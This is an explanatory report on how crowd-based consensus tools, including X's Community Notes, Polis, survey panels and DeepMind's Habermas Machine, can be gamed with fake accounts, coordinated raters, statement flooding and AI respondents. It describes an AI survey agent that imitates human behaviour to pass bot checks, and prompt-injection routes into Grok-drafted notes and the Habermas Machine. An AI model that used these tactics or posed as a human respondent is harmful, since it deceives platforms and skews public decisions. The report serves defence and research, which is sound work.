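Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm tries to predict every rating with a formula that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

Raters who like most notes have high leniency. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single scale with zero in the middle, so their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm uses only the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, and finds the values that make its predictions as accurate as possible, a method called matrix factorization. On X, the resulting scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

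Under the basic rule, X shows a note to everyone only if its quality score is above 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm penalizes large values of both scores, but it penalizes quality five times as heavily as viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03; Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). When shared viewpoint could explain a note's popularity, the algorithm therefore attributes most of that popularity to viewpoint, so one camp's support isn't enough.

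Suppose 70 people, about the average for a note, all have a viewpoint of +0.5 and rate a note "helpful". The overall mean and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17, which leaves 0.66 of each rating for the other terms to explain. The best fit gives the note a viewpoint of 0.69, which accounts for 0.34, and a quality of 0.28, which accounts for most of the rest. The note stays hidden although every rater liked it. The table shows the same calculation for other groups, with the raters' viewpoints held fixed. (The real algorithm estimates everything together.)

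| Who rated the note | Quality | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.28 | No |
| 700 people at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.29 | No |
| 35 at +0.5 "helpful", 35 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 0.14 | No |
| 67 at +0.5 and 3 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.41 | Yes |
| 35 at +0.5 and 35 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.57 | Yes |

Adding 630 supporters from the same camp barely changes the result, but three ratings from the other camp are enough to put the note over the threshold. This makes the algorithm hard to overwhelm with numbers, but it also gives a few ratings great influence if they seem to come from the other camp.

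### Accounts that only seem to disagree

The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings. An operator who controls several accounts can therefore use their rating histories to make some look left-wing and others right-wing, then have them all support the same note. Selvam is at Stanford, but four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, so the paper is partly X's own study of a weakness in its system.

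Selvam and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation using real data up to January 2025. They added 100 false accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes according to an assigned viewpoint. The algorithm placed these accounts between −0.4 and 0.4, a range that includes much of the real population. The researchers then calculated how many more ratings each recent note would need to cross the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

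| Notes with a quality score below | False accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | False accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 10.7%" assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts achieved, so 7% is the better estimate for notes below the median. The attack works mainly on notes that are already fairly close to the threshold and fails completely on those that raters clearly reject. "Quality" here means the algorithm's own score, so a low-scoring note may be accurate but unpopular with one camp.

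In the worked example, four false accounts at −0.4 would raise the score of the note that 70 people at +0.5 had liked, from 0.28 to 0.42. The note that 35 people on the other side had rejected would need nearly 50 such accounts. Bridging therefore protects readers well when both camps have rated a note, but much less when only one has.

### When "not helpful" raises the score

For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at zero is the note's quality. Changing the ratings at one end of the line can therefore move its height at zero in an unexpected direction.

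Suppose 70 people at −0.5 have all rated a note "helpful", which gives it a quality of 0.28. Three people at −1 then rate it "not helpful". The line's downward slope becomes less steep, and its height at zero, which is the note's quality, rises to 0.41. If those three people had rated the note "helpful", its quality would have risen only to 0.31. Their "not helpful" ratings make the note look less partisan (its viewpoint moves from −0.69 to −0.29), so the algorithm attributes more of the 70 people's approval to quality.

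This can happen without dishonesty, since three sincere people with extreme views would have the same effect. Selvam and colleagues call the property arguably undesirable and say that exploiting it would rarely be an attacker's best strategy. The effect requires existing raters with very similar viewpoints and a new rater who is more extreme on the same side. X's rule requiring minimum support from both sides would also keep this note hidden, because nobody on the other side has approved it.

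### What $30.50 pays for

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of lifting one note as

software + (ratings × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings × cost of a rating).

They estimate that the software costs almost nothing. Each account costs $3, the monthly price of a cheap prepaid phone number, because X requires a verified number. Each rating costs five cents, for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings, each from a separate account, would therefore cost $30 + $0.50 = $30.50.

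That figure is too low for an attacker who starts with no accounts. Accounts must be six months old before they can rate notes, and if each must keep its phone number for that whole time, the ten numbers cost $180. The formula also omits the ratings that give each account its apparent viewpoint. At 100 ratings per account, as in the simulation, these would add $50 and bring the total to about $230, though the attacker could then reuse the accounts on other notes. AI agents could do the rating for almost nothing, but they would still need the phone numbers, which make up most of the cost.

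The estimate also covers only the core formula. It leaves out X's checks for coordinated accounts and assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. Once X starts showing a note, many more people rate it, and they may vote it down again. The $30.50 is best read as the price of briefly defeating the formula, not of keeping a bad note on a popular post.

### Keeping accurate notes hidden

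An attacker may gain more by hiding a correction than by publishing a false one. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could also lower the scores of many displayed notes below 0.40. X makes this slightly harder by sometimes keeping a displayed note up until its score falls below 0.39.

The known campaigns on X have aimed to suppress corrective notes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by Conservative Party accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts "not helpful" and often added their own notes saying that no correction was needed. Notes on 84 posts seem to have disappeared at a higher rate than usual. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the five accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct.

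Open appeals for votes may also work. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note correcting one of its claims. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though this might have happened anyway, since ratings often change as more people see a note. The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The subscribers may have been ordinary people with sincere opinions, in which case a search for false accounts wouldn't find them.

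Truong and colleagues used simulations to test how many hostile raters the whole system could withstand. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed as they are on X, and ran X's open-source code on them. Because they had set each note's true quality, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. The hostile raters rated poor notes honestly but usually rejected notes that were good enough to publish.

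The system broke down when about 12% of raters did this consistently. It then published only unhelpful notes. The hostile raters didn't need to coordinate. When they targeted only one side's notes, about 20% of raters could suppress all the good ones, and the other side's notes were unaffected. The share needed fell to as little as 5% when honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to their politics.

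A filter that should have stopped this failed at the same point. X discards raters whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. This worked while hostile raters were scarce, but once they reached about 12%, they changed the verdicts, so their own ratings began to match. The filter has the same weakness as paying people for agreement, and so does Rating Impact, a score that contributors must build up by matching final verdicts before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that Rating Impact may encourage people to rate notes the way they expect the majority to.

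The simulation makes manipulation look easier than it is in some ways and harder in others. Twelve per cent of the 1.15 million people who had rated notes on X by mid-2025 would be about 138,000 accounts, far more than anyone is likely to run unnoticed. The simulated raters could also recognise a note's true quality, and the study applied only the basic publication rule, without X's later checks. But an attacker who cares about one post doesn't need 12% of all raters. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so about 11 hostile ratings would make up 12% of them. An account that rates one note dishonestly and the rest honestly would also pass the two-thirds filter.

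Even without hostile raters, the algorithm left roughly 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished in the simulation's basic setting. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it left only about 1% unpublished. The two tests differed in other ways, but a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the difference.

### Defences, speed and openness

Every extra check can delay a correction, and corrections are already slow. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note, while most people see a post in its first hours. In a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes, only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear.

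X's correlated-rater detection looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's quality without them to see how much the result changes. This is the most direct defence against an operator who reuses accounts, since each attack adds to the evidence. It need not delay ordinary notes, but it has little evidence to use when accounts act together only once. People with similar politics, or honest users who copy the same AI system's judgement, may also resemble a coordinated group.

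A related check recalculates a note's quality score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too far, the note has to collect more ratings. The check would catch a few AI-run accounts that rate all day, though an operator could spread the ratings over more accounts. It also delays some notes because dedicated volunteers did much of the rating.

X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero. This rule blocks a note that only one camp supports, even if the formula would approve it. It does little against simulated diversity, because the fake accounts are already on both sides. In the worked example, the four accounts that raised the note's score would also have met the minimum. A higher minimum would cost attackers a few dollars more per note and might prevent honest notes on obscure posts from ever qualifying.

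The most promising defence is population sampling. People normally choose which notes to rate, so attackers can all rate the one they care about. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It now scores each note a second time using only the ratings it asked for, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. A false account affects the second score only if X happens to ask it to rate that note.

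If X asked 1% of accounts about a given note (an illustrative figure, not X's published rate), an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. The estimated cost would rise from $30.50 to about $3,000, the price of 1,000 accounts. A political campaign could afford that, but would struggle to hide 1,000 accounts with phone numbers and six months of history from the other checks. The argument for sampling as a defence relies more on this cost model than on measured results.

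Sampling slows the system and restricts participation less than most alternatives, because everyone can still rate any note. It depends on enough people answering X's requests and on X choosing fairly whom to ask. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, a large difference between the scores keeps a note hidden, so sampling can block a false consensus but can't restore a good note that hostile raters have voted down. X would need a separate rule for that, perhaps restoring a note when the invited raters support it.

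Selvam and colleagues are less enthusiastic about other options. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive but exclude some honest contributors. Requiring raters to prove they are human would make every rating take more effort, and a higher quality threshold would hide more good notes. Measuring viewpoints on several scales would make diversity harder to fake, but the algorithm might then reward agreement between people who differ only in tone or sense of humour. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps a single scale "to avoid overfitting" (fitting accidental patterns in the data) and expects to add more as the data grow.

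X could also stop publishing its ratings and code, which attackers can use to test an attack beforehand. That would make the software part of an attack harder, but it would have prevented the studies by Selvam and Truong and probably Indicator's investigation. Truong and colleagues note that Meta and TikTok don't give outsiders the access needed for such tests. Keeping the 48-hour delay seems a reasonable compromise, since it keeps attackers from seeing the scores live but lets researchers check them later.

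### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. They can propose notes but can't rate them, Analytics India Magazine reported when X announced the programme, so people still decide which notes appear. An operator who wants an AI agent to rate notes has to pass it off as a person, because X offers no public interface for submitting ratings.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X staff (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), describes the rules for AI writers. Each writer needs an account with a verified phone number and email address. X first checks the writer's latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. Of the 65 accounts that started this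 process, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active in June 2026.

After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is

(notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all its notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings.

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Writers with good results also get longer lists of posts that may need notes. These rules discourage spam, but they reward approval and don't directly test accuracy. They also apply to each account separately, so an operator with several successful accounts can publish much more.

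The role of AI writers in Community Notes has grown quickly. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI accounts that wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18% of their notes, more than double the rate for human writers. By early May, AI accounts wrote nearly 59% of helpful notes, according to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

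Much of this output comes from X. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and took this as a sign that hobbyists and researchers were gaining power over fact-checking. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) found that X runs the six dominant contributors. In June, X's Community Writer, which uses versions of the company's Grok model, proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those displayed. It submitted about 1,400 notes a day, which would take at least three accounts at the maximum quota.

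Independent AI writers have had mixed results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one and found that 13% of its notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human notes in their sample. It still did better than 85% of human writers, because a few people write many of the successful notes. Its notes also arrived later, so they received fewer ratings.

### The raters' limited attention

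AI can produce notes faster than volunteers can judge them. X's AI writer tries to save volunteers' time by choosing posts that are likely to get a successful note, filtering its drafts and deleting notes that do badly at first. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report that its notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of the notes displayed. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. The daily number of helpful notes on X rose by 86% in a little over a year.

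That is an improvement, but a system built to win agreement may avoid posts where agreement is unlikely. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that people propose notes on difficult claims as often as on easy ones, but raters tend not to engage with the notes on difficult claims. DiResta describes false claims that the vote in the Los Angeles mayoral race was rigged against Spencer Pratt. Officials and fact-checkers disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems wrote notes on them, but none of the notes got through the rating process. An attacker may not need false accounts to block a note on such posts, because one camp can block it by withholding approval. When few honest people rate a note, a small group of false accounts also makes up a larger share of the raters.

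The deletion step could create a new opening for manipulation. X's writer checks its ratings every minute and may withdraw a note after only three or four if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. A small group that voted "not helpful" early might therefore cause X's own software to delete an accurate note. Checks that only affect which notes are displayed would not prevent this, because the note would already be gone. Other writers could still propose another, and X could require a few ratings from invited contributors before deleting a note, although that would use more of the attention X is trying to save.

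Users also influence what AI writers work on. X builds its lists of posts partly from users' requests for notes, and passes popular suggested sources to its writer. An operator with many accounts could try to direct the writer towards an opponent's posts or a misleading source. X gives more weight to people whose earlier requests led to helpful notes, but an attacker can build up such a record too. Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to send written suggestions on notes that Grok drafts (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). A suggestion could contain a prompt injection, though raters would still see the resulting note before the public did.

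Relying on one company's models to write so many notes is risky even if nobody attacks the system. A blind spot in Grok could leave the same kind of claim uncorrected across thousands of posts, because raters can't approve a note that nobody has written. Human writers still provide some protection. Of the posts that had a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI proposals. But 42% had only AI proposals, so raters had no human-written alternative to compare them with.

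## Polis and other maps of public opinion

Like Community Notes, Polis looks for agreement across camps. Community Notes uses matrix factorization to place people on a continuous scale, while Polis sorts them into a few separate groups and favours statements that every group supports. A small group therefore has as much influence as a large one, which protects real minorities but also rewards anyone who can create a fake group.

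The best-known use of Polis is Taiwan's 2015 public consultation about Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues report in their paper *Polis* (2021) that close to 2,000 people took part and split into a group for Uber and a group against it. But nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport.

### From votes to groups

A Polis conversation works in five steps:

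1. The organiser, or convener, usually writes some opening statements, and participants can add their own in up to 140 characters.
2. Participants see one statement at a time. Polis records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and fills in the statements a person hasn't seen with the average vote on each.
3. Principal component analysis turns the votes into a two-dimensional map.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
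5. Polis calculates how strongly all the groups support each statement.

If a conversation has 100 statements, each person's votes are a point in a 100-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. These two directions become the axes of the map. In the Uber conversation, they captured 22% and 6% of the variation in people's votes, so the map left out the other 72%.

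People who vote only a few times are hard to place. Polis normally leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every available statement. It also moves people with few votes outwards, because it fills in their missing votes with averages, which would otherwise pull them towards the centre.

Polis starts each calculation of its groups from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 conversations with at least 100 voters each, and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. The result matched Polis's number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Neither number is necessarily right. Polis also can't report fewer than two groups, and this minimum may be part of the reason when it reports that the public has split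 into two camps.

### A group that doesn't exist

Small and colleagues call the score in the last step group-aware consensus. For each group, Polis estimates the share who agree as

(number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2),

then multiplies the groups' shares together. The added numbers keep one or two votes from producing an extreme estimate, and a group with no votes on a statement counts as 50%.

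Suppose two real groups each support a statement at 0.9. Multiplying these values gives a score of 0.81. If 18 false accounts form a third group and all disagree, that group's support is calculated as 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, and the score falls to about 0.04. The same accounts can also change the ranking by supporting other statements.

| Statement | Support in the two real groups | Score without the false group | Support in the false group | Score with the false group |
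|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lukewarm compromise | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| One side's demand | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The shared view drops from first place to last, behind a demand that one real group rejects. *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the documentation from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the formula is designed to let one small, united group block a high score. It also warns that scores can vary greatly depending on how the software draws the groups.

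The attack works only if the software treats the false accounts as a separate group. The median conversation in Gelauff's study had 332 participants, so 18 extra accounts would make up about 5% of the total. If Polis placed them in one of two equally large real groups, the shared view's score would fall only to about 0.73. To form a separate group, the accounts have to vote like one another, and unlike everyone else, on many statements. That also makes them easier to detect, and an operator who varies their votes to hide this risks having the software spread them among the real groups.

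A convener who suspects a false group can recalculate the results without it, but shouldn't remove a group merely for being small and united, because real minorities look like that too. Evidence about the accounts would help distinguish the two, but Polis collects little by default. Gelauff notes that it identifies participants by a browser cookie, so one person who clears their cookies may count as several. Conveners can require a login instead. The Dutch government's algorithm register describes a version of Polis with registered users, though the entry says that "no specific risks are foreseen".

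Other scoring rules would change what a false group can do. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Conveners typically define the groups in advance, so an attacker has to pose as a member of a real group, where honest votes dilute the false ones.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping fixed groups. One of its measures looks at every pair of people who support a statement and adds up how often the two disagree about other statements. False accounts couldn't veto a statement under this rule, because only its supporters affect the total. They could still promote one by supporting it while disagreeing with everyone else about other statements. The paper reports that its measures work much better than Polis's when votes are missing, but that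 doesn't make them safe against false votes.

### Which statements people see

An attacker can also influence which statements get votes. Polis picks each participant's next statement at random, with a probability proportional to

[agree share × (1 − pass share) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]².

Extremity measures how far the statement separates people on the map. The last term favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

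The first few votes strongly affect how often a statement is shown. If two statements are equally extreme, one with five "agree" votes is 36 times as likely to come up next as one with five "disagree" votes, and about 1,300 times as likely as one with five passes. A few accounts that disagree with or pass on a statement early could therefore make it rarely appear. Participants can't choose which statement they see next, so it is harder to target a particular one, but an AI agent that is always online would see many statements while they were new.

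Polis could prevent this by showing each statement at random until it had, say, 30 votes. Gelauff found that a bug had a similar effect between March 2025 and July 2026, making all statements equally likely to appear. But when statements appear at random, people use more of their votes on ones that hardly anyone supports.

Flooding a conversation with statements uses up participants' limited attention. The median participant casts 28 votes in a first session, and only about 8.5% of participants are known to return for another. Where conveners approve most new statements, the median participant votes on just 15% of the available statements. A language model could write hundreds of versions of one idea, each worded differently enough to pass for a separate contribution.

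The duplicates could also distort the map without any false votes. If 30 statements repeat the same point about parking, people who disagree about parking will disagree on all 30, and the main axis will shift towards that issue. Gelauff's early simulations suggest that the groups can change considerably when the analysis accounts for which statements derive from others. Conveners could merge near-duplicates before the final analysis. Any written summary should wait until then, because summaries, including those that language models write, are based on the groups and points of consensus (*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, 2023).

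### The convener's influence

Moderation is the main defence against a flood of statements. Conveners had to approve each statement before it appeared in about half the conversations whose moderation policy Gelauff could establish. Conveners rejected roughly 45% of the 37,000 submitted statements. Polis doesn't tell people whether a moderator accepted their statement. Its calculations ignore votes on statements that a moderator later removes.

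The power to moderate statements gives a convener with an outside stake more influence than most attackers could gain with false accounts. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". The public data show which statements a convener rejected but not when, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct what participants saw. A time-stamped log of moderation decisions would make abuse easier to detect.

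Honest conveners shape the results too. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and 70% of these had majority agreement, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. The difference may arise because conveners write opening statements to reveal disagreement, but participants may also learn from the statements they see which kinds are popular.

The number of available statements seems to affect how much people vote. In conversations with few statements, the median participant cast 33 votes and covered 93% of the statements. In open-ended conversations, the median was 27 votes in the same amount of time. These comparisons don't prove cause and effect, because the two kinds of conversation had different conveners and audiences. Still, a short list would give each statement more honest votes and leave less room for a flood of statements, though it would also give the convener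 more control over the agenda.

None of the studies discussed here documents an AI attack on a Polis conversation. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of "vote-integrity concerns" but doesn't explain what happened in them. The weaknesses above follow from Polis's published formulas, and nobody has yet shown how often an attacker could exploit them in practice.

### Flooding by real people

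Identity checks would stop false accounts but not a coordinated group of real ones. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) modelled this problem in a system where people vote for or against a proposal and give their reasons. Each of 1,000 simulated voters saw up to 20 arguments from each side. The system ranked each argument by its number of endorsements plus a share of the endorsements of any argument it supported or rebutted.

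The attackers voted sincerely, but they all submitted arguments built on the same two reasons and linked these arguments to the most popular ones on both sides. The near-identical arguments inherited that popularity and pushed others off the list. Alssadi and colleagues measured what share of the reasons raised so far a typical voter saw.

| Attackers | Each link passes on all endorsements | Each link counts by how many people made it |
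|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 81% |
| 5% of voters | 65% | 73% |
| 25% of voters | 34% | 46% |

Limiting the influence of links helped, but when a quarter of the voters were attackers, voters still missed more than half the reasons. Alssadi and colleagues suggest a filter that holds back arguments whose reasons are already on the list. This should work better because it targets repetition directly, but someone would have to decide which arguments give the same reason.

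The simulation doesn't show how Polis would respond, because Polis doesn't link statements to each other and ranks them differently. The simulation is described as "LLM-based", but it used text templates instead of a language model. Because its voters never changed their minds, it measures what people get to read, not whether the attack changes a decision.

### AI respondents in surveys

Online surveys face the same threat, and researchers have tested it more directly. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It had an invented age, income, education and political party, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch inattentive people and bots. When given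 tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, it usually claimed it couldn't do them.

Adding one sentence to the AI respondent's instructions was enough to bias its answers. Asked to name America's main military rival, it chose China 86% of the time, but only 12% of the time after it was instructed never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. When told to favour one political party, it still reported its assigned party accurately, so a check on the sample's political balance would not detect the bias.

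Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls just before the 2024 US election. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per response. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, which a careful reader would treat as a tie. The false respondents would also have to join the survey panel and receive an invitation. Westwood thinks polls that select people by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

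Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where companies track devices and behaviour over time. They also point out that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the result. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing one survey and staying in a panel is sound.

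Newer evidence partly supports both sides. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried out detection tests on 211 people in person, then used the five best on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the platform that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have come from humans who pasted text or looked up answers.

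The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer with full access to them built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned only $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that such an agent couldn't make money from surveys. That wouldn't deter someone with a stake in the results, since 52 responses would cost about $324. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often is therefore a more important defence than the agent's cost.

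### Twenty thousand emails about gas appliances

Public consultations often lack even these checks. In June 2025, the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick.

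When the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to it or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). That is serious evidence that some of the 20,000 comments were false, but it doesn't show how many. Other senders may have agreed to let software write for them, as people have long signed form letters. In February 2026, it was still unclear who had paid for the campaign and whether anyone had broken the law. In March, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

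It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result, though one switched vote would have produced a tie. An agency can reduce the risk by contacting a random sample of senders before it votes and publishing how many confirm their comments. It can also weigh distinct arguments instead of counting emails, so that 20,000 versions of one objection count no more than one clear statement of it. But officials who want to know how many residents object would still need a properly sampled poll.

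## Consensus statements written by language models

Polis ranks statements that its participants wrote. A language model can use everyone's opinions to write one new statement for the whole group. This spares people from voting on dozens of near-duplicates, but it feeds every participant's text into the model that writes the result.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-studied system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested on British volunteers in groups of about five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give details of the voting. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a session has six steps:

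1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model reads one member's opinion beside each draft and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. It does this for every member.
4. The machine runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
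5. The members rank those four statements themselves, and a second election picks one.
6. The members write critiques of it. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, the members rank them, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of such victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory, and picks the statement with the strongest chains.

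The main study appeared in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis. Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the machine's developers, report that groups ended less divided than they began and liked the revised statements better than the first ones. The simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. The participants were volunteers with no stake in the outcome, and the developers ask whether people would take part in good faith if the results affected real policy.

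### Exaggeration, critiques and instructions

The machine treats the views people submit as sincere. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may learn to steer it through repeated use, even without understanding exactly how it works. AI agents could learn much faster, because anyone can build a similar machine from ordinary chatbots and an agent could try hundreds of wordings on that copy before submitting one.

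The simplest tactic is to exaggerate. Suppose the machine added up predicted ratings from 1 to 7. Four members would rate statement A 5 and statement B 4, and the fifth would rate A 3 and B 5, so A would win by 23 to 21. If the fifth member wrote so vehemently that the model predicted a 1 for A and a 7 for B, B would win by 23 to 21. Rankings prevent this, because A wins by four votes to one however strongly the fifth member feels. But the drafting model also receives the vehement opinion, and rankings don't limit how much it influences the drafts.

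Participants might also exploit the critique round. In the main study, the machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, but after the critiques it gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. A participant who knew this might save their demands for the critique round, or present themselves as a neglected minority. Nobody seems to have tested whether either tactic works.

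The third tactic is prompt injection. A participant asked whether Scotland should leave the UK could answer by telling the model to drop its task and explain why leaving would be good.

### Ballots that nobody cast

A voting rule's guarantees apply to the ballots it receives, and in the simulated election those ballots are a model's guesses about what members prefer. Suppose the model correctly predicts which of two statements a person prefers 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), with independent errors. The simulated election then picks the statement most members don't prefer about 15% of the time if five members split four to one, and about 35% of the time if they split three to two. Errors may also be more common for some members than others, since language models can be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. The members' own votes can correct a mistake only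 if a better statement is among the four that survive the simulated election.

Unlike voters in an ordinary election, participants also influence the options they vote on. Every opinion affects every draft the language model writes, so an attacker who tilts all the drafts doesn't need to win the vote.

Chooi and colleagues doubt that Schulze is the right rule even if the predictions are perfect. The machine's developers chose it partly because adding exact copies of a statement doesn't change the result. That guarantee doesn't cover the paraphrases that language models produce, which people may rank slightly differently. The rule also lets a slim majority override everyone else. When a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins if 51% of people slightly prefer it.

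Chooi and colleagues propose a standard called the proportional veto core. For example, 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. Members can meet the standard by taking turns striking out drafts. With 26 drafts and five members, each strikes out the five remaining drafts they like least, and the last one wins. In simulations with ChatGPT-generated preferences, the Schulze voting method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard.

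This rule would also limit a false group's power more than Polis does. A group with 5% of the accounts could block only statements that it ranked below about 95% of the alternatives, whereas in Polis it might block almost any statement. But the alternatives are the model's own drafts, so the protection weakens if an attacker can influence the model.

Generative social choice, a framework by Fish and co-authors, selects several statements instead of one. Chooi and colleagues explain that it can therefore guarantee minorities representation without requiring every statement to express common ground. In a set of five statements for 100 people, for example, a group of 20 with a shared view should get a statement that reflects it. The guarantee depends on correctly judging how much a given person would like a given statement and which possible statement would best suit a given group. If a language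 model makes these judgments from what people wrote, the guarantee covers the views they expressed, whether or not they are sincere. If 20 of the 100 accounts were fake and expressed the same invented view, they would also be entitled to a statement.

### Tests of prompt injection

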